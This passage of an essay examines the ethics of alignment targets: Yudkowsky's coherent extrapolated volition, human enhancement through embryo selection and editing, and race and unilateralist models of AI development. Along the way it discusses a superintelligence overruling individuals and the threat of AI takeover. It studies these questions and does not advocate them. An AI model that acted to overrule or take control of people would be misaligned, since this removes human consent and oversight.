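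Yudkowsky had second thoughts about these rules before he published them, because requiring so much agreement for every change might prevent people from ever replacing the programmers' first design with a better one. He left the rules in the paper but no longer thought that they necessarily belonged in the starting procedure. He called the essay obsolete because it confused CEV as a way of getting started with CEV as a pleasant world to live in. He kept the first idea, so LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is a little misleading when it reports that he considered CEV itself obsolete almost at once. Humanity might use CEV to choose a constitution, a quite different AI or no AI at all.

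### Why the team should not write in its own values

Such an elaborate procedure might seem unnecessary if the team members are decent people, since they could write down good principles and tell the machine to follow them.

The list would be too short. Yudkowsky argues that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and that a machine that perfectly understood only ten of them would trample on the rest. For example, it might keep everyone safe by taking away their liberty. The list could also be wrong. Slavery once seemed normal to many people who thought themselves decent, and people today presumably accept something their descendants will find just as horrifying. A team that writes in its own values would make its blind spots permanent. CEV is supposed to predict what people would come to regret and avoid it now.

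He also thinks that writing the team's values into the AI would be unfair even if those values were quite good. He calls the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no bigger vote than anyone else, and in his view they would be hijacking the destiny of humankind if they gave themselves one.

Yudkowsky tests this with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to build a controllable superintelligence and frightened enough of their own mistakes to want advice. One of them asks what they would tell an atheist American Jew who was about to build one. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be pointless because he would ignore it. They need advice that each side could accept from the other. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to extrapolate the wishes of the whole world. The terrorists expect wiser people to embrace Islam, the American expects something else, and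 neither has a motive to fight over who writes the first design.

This argument persuades only people who suspect they might be wrong. Yudkowsky's other invented character, Dennis, thinks fairness means that Dennis should own the world, and he would try to finish first. Yudkowsky sets aside teams like that and says he doesn't know whether cautious teams would still have something to fight over. CEV may make the race less attractive to people who would rather not race, but it does little to deter the others.

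CEV also restricts its programmers. Once the procedure is running, they must not adjust it to get a result they prefer, because that would be taking over the world. They may refuse to go on at any point until the AI is irrevocably in motion. They might also appoint a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no.

If the answer is no, the team may start again with another reasonable definition of what humanity wants, but Yudkowsky allows only about three tries. Choosing among three outcomes gives the team log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits of influence over the future. Choosing among sixteen would give it 4 bits, and the team would in effect be picking the future it likes.

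### Would people agree, and on what?

The obvious worry about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is that people may keep disagreeing however much they learn. *Time to think about ASI constitutions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes CEV for relying on rather strong assumptions about how people's views would converge.

Yudkowsky replies that many disagreements come from factual mistakes, bad reasoning or impulses that people would disown. He adds that hostile wishes tend to cancel out. The hatred between Israelis and Palestinians pulls in opposite directions, while people who love everyone pull the same way. This is a hopeful guess about psychology, and he offers no data for it. His safer reply is that the procedure never forces agreement. The result may be that humanity wants nothing in particular, or has only a few wishes in common. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition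 (alignment target)*, a later restatement, suggests that nearly everyone might share the wish not to be turned into paperclips. A machine that acted only on such wishes would give emergency help and leave people to run their own lives. That would be worth a great deal, but it falls well short of settling what a good future contains.

I think it's more troubling that people might agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky himself describes a scenario he calls "a real possibility", in which 80% of humanity would grow into selfish people who might vote to exclude the other 20%, or to let anyone with a computer create and torture conscious beings.

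He refuses to write a list of inalienable rights into the first design, though that would seem to be the natural protection. If he wrote down ten, he says, he would get at least three wrong, and he would resent a similar list from al-Qaeda. He hopes that humanity would choose a bill of rights for itself, and he relies on the Last Judge to say no if it chose something awful. A defender of individual rights would hardly accept this, because when it matters most, the rights of the minority depend on the judgement of one person whom the programmers picked.

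### Who chose the procedure, and who is left out

Nobody outside the project would have asked for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The team decides how far to extrapolate, in what order to apply the steps, and whose minds to include. Yudkowsky concedes that handing the decision to humanity "is still a decision", and that different starting definitions could lead to different final procedures, each acceptable by its own standards.

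Yudkowsky replies that somebody has to write the first version, and that the team can at least choose one that doesn't favour its members. The result can then rewrite the procedure. In a later mailing-list message he insisted that, if everything worked, humanity's volition would decide the AI's own code, rather than being an outside authority that the AI tries to satisfy.

That answers the charge of selfishness fairly well, but it does less to answer the objection about consent. The AI would consult its prediction of the girl in Azerbaijan, and she herself might object to the whole thing. Yudkowsky would not let a human friend treat her that way. He writes that in ordinary life, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision stands, because people are bad at guessing what others would want and too fond of interfering. He thinks a genie is different, because one that warned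 Fred and then carried out a fatal wish would be more or less murdering him. He may be right, but letting a machine overrule a person on the grounds that she would eventually agree requires great confidence in the machine.

The procedure starts from the humans alive when the machine is built, which leaves out chimpanzees and everyone not yet born. Yudkowsky would let the extrapolated majority decide whether chimpanzees get a say in the next round. He argues against simply starting from each individual's separate wishes because a six-month-old baby may have no wish to become an adult human, and a machine that took the baby's present mind literally might turn it into some kind of super-infant. If humanity's combined wishes come first, people can still choose a more individualist system later, whereas separate individuals would have no way to rewrite the system that separated them.

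The chimpanzee's position remains weak, because under CEV its interests count only as much as humans would come to care about them. If people who knew more and thought longer were still indifferent to animals, animals would get nothing. Bostrom avoided this by saying outright that other sentient creatures should probably have a share. But a team that built his view into the machine would be writing in a value of its own, and Yudkowsky would have to object to that even if he agreed with the value.

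### Where the idea stood in 2025

The Singularity Institute is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and its best-known recent publication is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Aligned to whom?*, on the book's website, discusses coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) mostly in a footnote. Yudkowsky and Soares still like the idea. They would extrapolate all living humans because that is the obvious choice for quarrelling parties to settle on, though they don't claim it is ideal. Much as in 2004, animals and other beings would have some influence through the people who care about them, or who would care if they knew more.

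For now, though, they argue that it makes no difference whose goals would be best, because nobody can reliably put any particular goal into an AI. They also consider the discussion harmful, because anyone who believes that the first builder gets to decide what a superintelligence does will see it as a prize and race to build it. They think it would instead kill everyone, including the winner. In their view, the question for now is whether to hurry toward superintelligence, and deciding what to do with one can wait until somebody knows how to aim it. Arbital attaches a similar condition to CEV, which it describes as something to do with a very advanced AI only if you are extremely confident that you can align it on complicated targets.

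Yudkowsky had already written in 2004 that choosing a good goal was not the hardest part, and he compared arguing about it to planning the victory party before the battle. He announced that members of his mailing list would have to donate $10 to his institute for 48 hours of speculation about what CEV would produce. His view of what a careful team should do changed more. In 2004 he hoped that his own institute would build superintelligence before somebody careless did, but by 2025 he and Soares wanted an international ban.

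Whose values an AI should follow matters unless developers have almost no ability to steer it. A developer that can partly steer its models has already begun to choose whose wishes they serve, whether or not it could control a superintelligence.

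## Enhancing humans: what is owed to those left unenhanced, 1993 to 2026

Yudkowsky designed coherent extrapolated volition to give a machine the goals that people would have if they were wiser. A more direct approach is to make people more intelligent, since they already have human goals. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge discussed this at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993, and some people who fear AI still hope it will work. But a team that enhances a few people also changes the position of everyone else, who will have to live alongside them and probably had no say in the decision.

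### Vinge's search for a safer route

Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Most people imagined this would come from an AI project, but Vinge also described enhancing human intelligence, which he called intelligence amplification. Most of his examples connect people to computers, such as human-computer teams at chess tournaments, software that helps a group think together, and nerves wired to silicon. He thought someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He argued that amplification should be much easier than pure AI because humans already have the abilities that are hardest to build.

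Vinge had also hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building AI, but by the end of the paper he couldn't. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge thought that a creature built from scratch might turn out more benign, because humans evolved to see competition as deadly. Chalmers later took comfort that enhanced humans would keep their basic values, but Vinge had worried that those values might include ruthlessness toward rivals.

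He doubted that the kinder values would last, either. A mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing, and he wondered how much sympathy it could have, after enough growth, for the person it used to be. A mind that feels little for its former self is unlikely to care much about the girl in Azerbaijan.

Vinge's paper comes closest to stating a duty when it discusses I. J. Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge paraphrases as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors". Vinge loved the idea but admitted that most of his friends didn't believe it, because it is hard to say what the stronger party gains. An enhanced person has a selfish reason to follow the rule only if she may later meet someone even stronger who cares how she behaved. The most Vinge could ask for unenhanced people was benign treatment, perhaps with the appearance of being in charge.

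### A crime against humanity

Later writers on enhancement concentrated on genetic changes, which governments had already restricted. *The Right to Design Babies*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group that opposes inheritable genetic changes, says that by the end of the 1990s most bioethicists, governments and international organisations agreed that making such changes would be wrong. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty of 1997, allows changes to the human genome only for medical purposes, and only if they do not aim to alter the genes of descendants.

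Three health lawyers wanted to extend the ban worldwide. In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) wrote that cloning and inheritable genetic alterations could be seen as "crimes against humanity of a unique sort", because these practices might change the human nature on which human rights depend. They conceded that the law did not yet recognise such a crime.

Annas and colleagues argue that if someone clones a person and then succeeds in improving on the copy, a new species or subspecies will emerge. Its members will probably regard ordinary humans as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter", while ordinary humans may foresee this and attack first. They therefore describe species-altering experiments as potential weapons of mass destruction and the unaccountable genetic engineer as a potential bioterrorist.

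On this view, a team that wants to enhance humans owes it to everyone else to wait until they have agreed. No scientist or company has the moral authority to redesign humans. The decision belongs to a body that represents everyone on the planet, and the only candidate is the United Nations. Annas and colleagues would put the burden of proof on the team by outlawing the work first, so that its supporters would have to change the law before starting. They dismissed the suggestion that everyone could share the improvements. Fewer than 10% of the world's people had access to contemporary medicine, so they called equal access to better genes "pie in the sky".

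Their draft treaty fits this argument poorly. It forbids anyone to start a pregnancy with an embryo, egg or sperm whose genes were intentionally modified. That would prevent a couple from correcting a gene for a fatal childhood disease, even though a child who escapes the disease threatens nobody. Choosing the most promising of several unmodified embryos would apparently remain legal, as would brain implants, even if they eventually produced a large gap in ability. The treaty was never adopted. Even a narrower proposal to ban human cloning stalled in November 2003, when a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend the talks, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003).

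*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) is a direct reply to the three lawyers. Bostrom doubted that enhancement would split humanity into two species, because people would probably adopt different enhancements to different degrees, and the enhanced would overlap with everyone else. He also pointed out that societies already contain people of very unequal strength and intelligence, and that laws stop the strong from enslaving the weak. The tallest 90% of people do not kill the shortest 10%, although in principle they could do so together.

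The comparison with height is only partly reassuring, because height doesn't help people make themselves taller or give them control of the police. Highly enhanced people might find further enhancements for themselves, and they would probably run many of the institutions meant to restrain them. The overlap that Bostrom expects also depends on enhancement spreading gradually. If a private project enhanced a few hundred children far beyond the present human range, nobody would fall between them and everyone else.

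Bostrom treats that extreme case separately. He says that anyone who creates a being or small group able to take over the planet must ensure it has humane inclinations and no psychopathic tendencies. Likewise, he says that anyone launching a supposedly friendly superintelligence should have to make a strong case that doing so is safer than the alternative. He and the lawyers both place a heavy duty on people whose projects could produce rulers of the world. They disagree about whether to ban the modest steps that might lead there, which Bostrom considers mostly good medicine.

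### Whether enhanced people would matter more

The political theorist Francis Fukuyama feared that enhanced humans, even if they never attacked anyone, would undermine the equal dignity of all humans, and that the unenhanced might lose some of their moral standing. Bostrom answers that moral standing is not a fixed stock to divide up. Western societies extended it to women, to men without property and to people who were not white, and they could extend it to posthumans without taking it from anyone. That history is only partly comforting, because it is about people at the bottom gaining the standing of those at the top, whereas the unenhanced would be dealing with newcomers above them.

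The philosopher Allen Buchanan gave the unenhanced a stronger defence in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He argued that personhood is a threshold, met by anyone who can weigh reasons and be accountable for their actions. Reasoning better earns no extra rights, which is why a brilliant physicist and a slow learner have an equal claim not to be killed. It is hard to say what further capacity would give someone a higher moral status. If Buchanan is right, enhanced people could be far more capable than everyone else and still have the same moral status.

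Nicholas Agar, another philosopher, disagreed in a 2013 paper. He argued from differences in moral status. A stone has none, and a mouse has some, since hurting it for fun is wrong, but many people would sacrifice mice to find a cure for cancer. Persons have more, and nobody may use them that way. Agar thought it would be odd if this series stopped with us. We can't describe the capacity that would give a being higher moral status than ours, just as a mouse can't describe moral reasoning. Such beings might have needs so important that it would be permissible to sacrifice ordinary people to meet those needs. Agar concluded that it would be wrong to create such beings, because ordinary people would face serious harm without adequate compensation.

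Buchanan's view seems better supported, since Agar relies on a capacity that nobody can specify. But it may not matter much to those left behind which of them is right, because enhanced people who wrongly believed they had a higher status would be just as dangerous as people who did have it. Enhanced people could also stop caring about the unenhanced. In a reply to Agar reported in IEET's *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, the sociologist James Hughes, who supports enhancement, asked whether it would be acceptable for some posthumans to "expunge all fellow-feeling for mere humans". A right to change one's own brain as one likes would seem to include that, so the unenhanced have good reason to want an exception.

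### More intelligence without better morals

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu raised a different objection in 2008. They feared that making people more intelligent would speed up science and put weapons of mass destruction within more people's reach. Doing great harm is usually easier than doing great good, so a few malicious people can do more harm than many decent people can do good. They did not oppose enhancement in general, and Savulescu had earlier argued that parents ought to select the best children they can.

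Suppose, as an illustration, that one adult in a million would release a deadly plague if they could make one. If 1,000 people have the skill, the chance that at least one of them would do this is about one in a thousand. If education, enhancement and better tools extend the skill to 100 million people, we should expect about a hundred who would. The danger grows even if people become no more malicious, and the victims would include people who never had access to the enhancement.

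Persson and Savulescu concluded that cognitive enhancement should come with moral enhancement, meaning biological or other changes that strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They thought moral enhancement should be compulsory if it proved safe. This remedy is the weakest part of their case. Nobody knows how to produce such a change reliably, and finding out might require more intelligent researchers. A government that could alter its citizens' consciences would also be dangerous. Their warning doesn't depend on the remedy, however. Even enhanced people who behave well will make discoveries that others can misuse, so an enhancement project has a duty to people far outside the clinic.

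### The arithmetic of embryo selection

All these writers assume that enhancement will make a large difference. Embryo selection is the method closest to use, and one can calculate roughly how much it could do. A couple goes through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic tests several embryos, and the couple implants the one with the highest polygenic score for the trait they want. A polygenic score adds up the many genetic variants that go with, say, higher intelligence test results, and gives each variant a weight according to how strongly it does so. The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is then:

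expected gain = expected maximum of *n* draws × standard deviation among the embryos × accuracy of the predictor

The first factor depends only on the number of embryos. If we draw ten numbers from a standard bell curve, the highest will average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The second factor is how much the embryos really differ. The third is the correlation between the score and the trait, which is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for a useless one.

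In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) considered future predictors much better than those then available. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports that they assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among a couple's embryos and simulated ten million couples. In effect, they also assumed a predictor with an accuracy of 1, meaning that it captures this whole spread. The best of ten embryos then gains 1.54 × 7.5 × 1, or about 11.5 points. The post compares this gain to the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

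Five years later, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) used an existing score in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*. They took the genomes of 919 young Greek men who had done cognitive tests, paired them at random and simulated the embryos that each pair would have. The score explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ, so its accuracy was the square root of 0.043, or 0.21. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the population. Scores vary less within a family, so we divide by the square root of two and get 10.6. The gain from ten embryos is then 1.54 × 10.6 × 0.21, or about 3.4 points. The simulations gave about 3 points, and about 2.5 with the five embryos that an IVF cycle typically produces.

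The table applies the formula to both sets of assumptions.

| Embryos | Expected maximum | IQ gain on the 2014 assumptions | IQ gain with the 2019 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 7.1 |

The two papers disagree mostly about the predictor. The 2019 method would give the 2014 figures only if the score explained half of all the variation in IQ, nearly twelve times as much as the real one did. Choosing from a thousand embryos gives only about twice the gain of choosing from ten (Karavani and colleagues estimate 1.7 times, using a rougher approximation for the first factor). A better score helps more, since quadrupling the share of variation it explains doubles the gain.

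Individual results would also vary widely around the average. Karavani and colleagues modelled a much better score, one that explained 15% of the variation in IQ, and assumed that the parents' own IQs supplied everything else that genes can predict. For a child selected from ten embryos of average parents, the 95% prediction interval would be 88 to 125, compared with 73 to 127 without selection. The selected child would still have about a one in four chance of scoring below the population average.

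They also checked real families with many grown-up children, using height, which is easier to predict than IQ. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, the child with the highest predicted height was the tallest in only 7 of the 28 families, and in 5 that child was shorter than the family average. Supporters of screening reply that the average gain is the wrong measure, because parents may care most about avoiding a rare but terrible outcome, just as they insure a house that will almost certainly never burn down. This is a fair point about disease, but avoiding rare diseases would not create a ruling class.

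Later estimates have not returned to the high figures. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which used the genetics of 2016 and 2017, put the upper limit for the best of ten embryos at 9 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* lowers it to about 6, even with the best score this kind of genetic study could ever produce, and notes that existing scores are much less accurate. This is partly because a score can reflect a family's advantages as well as its genes. If well-off families share certain variants, those variants will predict school results in the population without helping to choose between two embryos from the same family. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that companies therefore have to test their scores on siblings, who share a family background.

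Small gains from embryo selection could still matter if nearly everyone had them. An average rise of 3.4 IQ points would roughly double the number of people above 145. If only 1% of couples used the method, that number would rise by about 1%. At its present accuracy, embryo selection could give some families a slight advantage but could not create Vinge's elite.

In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, cross these to make new embryos, and repeat the process. Each round might take six months or less, so ten rounds could fit into five years. If each round gained as much as the first on the 2014 assumptions, the total would be 115 IQ points. However, an IQ of 215 has no clear meaning, and genetic predictions based on present-day people would probably become less reliable as the embryos became less like them. EA Forum's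 *Iterated embryo selection* describes the technique as a possible path to superintelligence and says that the main obstacle is deriving eggs and sperm from human stem cells, which scientists have managed in mice. Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary embryo selection to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years, and much larger ones if this obstacle were overcome. A team that overcame it would come much closer to the project that Annas and colleagues feared, and their draft treaty might not cover the technique.

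### From He Jiankui to the embryo companies

Unlike selection, editing can introduce variants that neither parent has. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls, Lulu and Nana, had been born from embryos he had edited. He had recruited seven couples in which the father had HIV and tried to make their children resistant to the virus. The work broke Chinese ethical guidelines, though these were not legally binding. Scientists and international organisations condemned it almost unanimously, partly because doctors already had safe ways to keep a father's HIV from infecting his child. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

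After the case, some scientists wanted to work out the conditions under which editing might go ahead. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) objected that this would abandon a restraint already required by law in more than 50 nations, including 29 that had ratified the Oviedo Convention. Its concern went well beyond the safety of the children, because it defended those bans as protecting human rights and the fundamental equality of all people.

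In January 2025 Peter Visscher, Loic Yengo, Christopher Gyngell and Julian Savulescu, who had warned about cognitive enhancement in 2008, published an analysis in *Nature* of what editing many genetic variants at once might achieve. They predicted that such editing could become feasible within three decades. In their model, changing a fairly small number of variants greatly reduced a person's risk of heart disease, diabetes, Alzheimer's disease and other common conditions. Editing scales better than embryo selection, because each useful edit adds its own effect, whereas each extra embryo to choose from adds less than the last. They acknowledged that the analysis was speculative and that such editing raised concerns about inequality.

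*Nature* ran a critical commentary alongside it, co-written by Shai Carmi, who had helped lead the 2019 study of embryo selection. The critics called editing embryos against common disease unsafe and unproven. Geneticists often know that a stretch of DNA is associated with a disease without knowing which variant in it is responsible, and a change that protects against one illness may increase the risk of another. Editing can also damage chromosomes. These doubts are stronger for intelligence, which is harder to measure than whether someone has had a heart attack.

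In May 2025 the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy and two allied organisations called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable gene editing. These groups represent people who develop gene therapies for existing patients, and another scandal could damage their field. Like the biologists who paused recombinant DNA work before the 1975 Asilomar conference, they asked for restraint in an area close to their own, but they had little to give up because their therapies do not alter embryos.

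*The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a San Francisco start-up working on embryo editing to prevent inherited disease, had raised $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and his husband. The company said it would not try to create a child unless research showed the method to be safe. If it ever moved from preventing disease to enhancement, Altman would have a stake in both advanced AI and human enhancement.

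Embryo screening is much further along. Biopolitical Times' *Polygenic Traits, Human Embryos, and Eugenic Dreams* reports that in 2019 a company co-founded by the physicist Stephen Hsu said it had screened human embryos for polygenic traits. In October 2024 *The Guardian* reported that Heliospect Genomics had told prospective clients its service could add more than six IQ points, about the maximum in the later estimate for ten embryos. In June 2025 Nucleus Genomics launched a product that let parents compare their embryos on predicted IQ as well as disease risk.

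There is little evidence that polygenic embryo screening helps a child. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls the screening experimental and says most of the data come from models rather than children. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* looked at breast cancer scores in embryos from couples who were already testing for serious inherited conditions. Choosing by score instead of by ordinary embryo quality typically changed the score ranking by only 10 to 12 points, and nobody knows whether this would affect a child's health. The study does not support routine use of polygenic screening on its own. For now, a screening company probably owes its main duty to the parents who pay it, which is to tell them how little benefit they are likely to get.

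### How the duties differ from those of an AI team

A team that edits an embryo puts one child at risk before anyone else, and that child cannot consent. Hans Jonas and Jürgen Habermas thought that editing embryos gave the living an objectionable power over those who come after them. Habermas feared that a person who knew others had programmed her genes would no longer feel like their equal. Bostrom answers that no child consents to genes that come by chance either, and that a person whose parents chose her genes is just as free. He accepts that society may forbid genuinely harmful changes.

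His answer works better for a cautious improvement than for an experiment. Nobody is to blame for a disease that arises by chance, but someone who edits genes is responsible for any new disease the edit causes, and the child may pass it on. Annas and colleagues doubted that anyone could ever test inheritable changes safely, because the test subjects would be children and their descendants. If they are right, respect for the first child would be reason enough to stop the project, before anyone had to consider the rest of humanity.

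An AI team has no such patient. Unlike an embryo, the girl in Azerbaijan could refuse if somebody asked her, but nobody has to enter her in a medical record or answer to her parents. A badly edited embryo would first harm one family, and doctors could see the damage while only a few such people existed. Even a completely successful edit would spread slowly, because the child would need about twenty years to grow up and her descendants would pass on the change over many generations. That gives a government time to notice a mistake and prosecute someone, as China did. With a superintelligence, the first serious mistake might affect everyone at once.

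The slow pace makes mistakes in enhancement easier to correct, but it also creates a problem for outsiders. Each decision to select or edit an embryo looks like a private matter between parents and a clinic, and each may be defensible on its own. The girl objects to the society that fifty years of these decisions would produce. No single clinic owes her a veto. But if the gains ever became large, she could reasonably claim that the methods should be open to her children too, or that the law should protect people who go without them.

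### Whether to enhance humans before building superintelligence

One way to protect unenhanced people is to enhance everyone. Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, proposed that a self-improving AI should raise human intelligence along with its own. The AI would improve in stages. At each stage, it would devise a test of whether humans were roughly as intelligent as itself, then find a way to change human nervous systems so that humans could pass. It could move on to the next stage only after they had passed.

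Cortese objected to coherent extrapolated volition because he thought it unethical to create anything that decides humanity's fate for it, however kindly. If everyone becomes superintelligent together, nobody is superintelligent relative to anyone else, and no single agent can take control. This is an appealing statement of what outsiders might ask for, because they would get a share of the power, whereas a share of the money would leave them dependent on whoever had the power.

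The plan has serious gaps, some of which Cortese acknowledged. An AI can change itself by rewriting a file, whereas humans need surgery, drugs or devices that nobody has invented. A person who changed too fast might also lose the sense of being the same person, and an AI might not care about that. He called for ways to balance the two speeds but offered none. He also claimed that his approach avoids the need for an AI whose goals stay fixed while it rewrites itself. This seems wrong, because an AI that stopped caring about human equality after one improvement would presumably leave humans out of the next. And he didn't explain what happens to people who refuse enhancement. Either they hold up the whole process, or the AI enhances them against their will, or they become the underclass he wanted to prevent.

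A simpler proposal is to stop work on superintelligence and enhance some humans first. Yudkowsky, who by 2025 wanted an international ban, has suggested using the time to make researchers intelligent enough to solve alignment. The argument is that enhancement is slower than AI development and easier to correct. Enhanced people would start with human feelings and a human upbringing, and others could get to know them for twenty years before giving them any responsibility. If the alignment problem is too hard for the people now working on it, better researchers might be the only safe way forward.

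The enhanced researchers will arrive too late unless a ban holds for several decades. A child born in 2027 would not turn 25 until 2052, and Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026. Screening might give that child three extra IQ points, which would not enable an average graduate to solve a problem that nobody else could. Iterated selection might do much more, but somebody first has to make it work in humans, and the children would still have to grow up. The prospect of the enhanced researchers' help is another reason to want a ban, but it doesn't make one more likely.

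Drugs or brain implants for adults would be faster if they worked, but nobody has shown that either can raise a healthy researcher's intelligence by nearly enough. Vinge mostly had in mind people working closely with computers, and that kind of amplification has arrived as AI assistants. But AI developers use these assistants to build better AI, which has shortened the time available.

Persson and Savulescu's warning also applies here. A programme could train its enhanced children in alignment, but it couldn't prevent some of them, at 25, from joining a company that builds more powerful AI. They might be better at making AI capable than at making it safe, and the pay would probably be higher. Anyone who offers enhancement as a reason for delay therefore has to explain how the ban would hold once the people best able to get around it grow up. The girl in Azerbaijan might still prefer that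 risk, since they would take decades to grow up and some of them might be on her side, though she would want to know who was choosing the embryos.

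## Races, acting alone and the claim that someone else will build it, 2010 to 2026

A team that thinks the world should wait for wiser researchers may still hurry because it fears that a less careful team won't wait. By 2023 DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all working towards very advanced AI, and each could name the others as a reason to carry on. That reason needs scrutiny, because a race can make every team less careful. A dangerous project can also go ahead without a race, even when most of the teams able to start it think it is a bad idea.

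### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

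A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI works. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. (Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would rather see a disaster than lose.)

The maximum μ measures how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. If μ is 10, a team that drops all its precautions gains one point, while capabilities can differ by as much as ten. If μ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable and the least careful one wins, so they all take no precautions.

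Suppose there are five teams, enmity is 1, μ is 2, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this ignorance was close to the real situation, because teams knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. The teams settle on a safety level of 0.4. To see why, consider a team at that level tempted to cut its safety by another 0.01.

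- Its chance of winning rises by 0.005, which is 0.01 divided by μ. Winning is worth 0.4 to it, because its AI works 40% of the time and it gets nothing from a rival's success. The gain is 0.002.
- It would have won one time in five anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster. The loss is also 0.002.

The gain and loss cancel, so no team has a reason to change, and the chance of disaster is 60%. With only two teams, each would win half the time anyway and has more to lose by cutting corners, so both choose complete safety. In general, the safety level is μ/(*en*), capped at 1. The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas, with μ still at 2.

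| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, as one would expect, but knowledge of capabilities, more surprisingly, makes it more dangerous. When all the capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but its safety depends on how far ahead it is. Suppose it leads by 0.1 and enmity is 1. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could overtake it by dropping just below 0.4, and would rather do that than lose. The leader is secure only at 0.1, where the runner-up would have to give up all its precautions to draw level. The leader therefore wins with a 90% chance of disaster.

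More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Weak teams then cut corners to compensate, but adding teams makes it less likely that a weak team wins. With enmity at 0.5 and μ, the importance of skill, at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rival teams merge, share technology or agree on common aims. Keeping capabilities secret would often help in their model too, but they warn that secrecy can destroy the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

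The model optimistically assumes that a team can achieve complete safety if it takes the time. Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that anyone can at present. The model also leaves out the option of building nothing and the people outside the teams. It is therefore better evidence about how a race affects the teams in it than about whether a team should enter.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone but disagree about whether a certain project would do good. Each of them can start the project alone.

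Suppose the project is harmful, and each of five teams has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41%. With twenty such teams, it would be about 88%. For *N* teams that each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

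Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. Even if the average bidder values a painting correctly, the winner is the one who overvalued it most, and so tends to pay too much. Likewise, the team that starts a harmful project is the one that most overestimated its benefits. In 1859 many people could have released European rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin, a grazier, thought a few would do little harm, and the one or two dozen he released were enough to start a plague.

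The 41% figure holds only if the teams' mistakes are independent. Frontier developers hire from the same universities and read the same papers, so they may well make the same mistakes. In that case, the chance that at least one team goes ahead falls towards 10%, but their agreement that something is safe is also weaker evidence that it is.

### A duty to defer, and where it fails

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone who could act alone for the common good should reduce their willingness to do so by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe several ways to comply.

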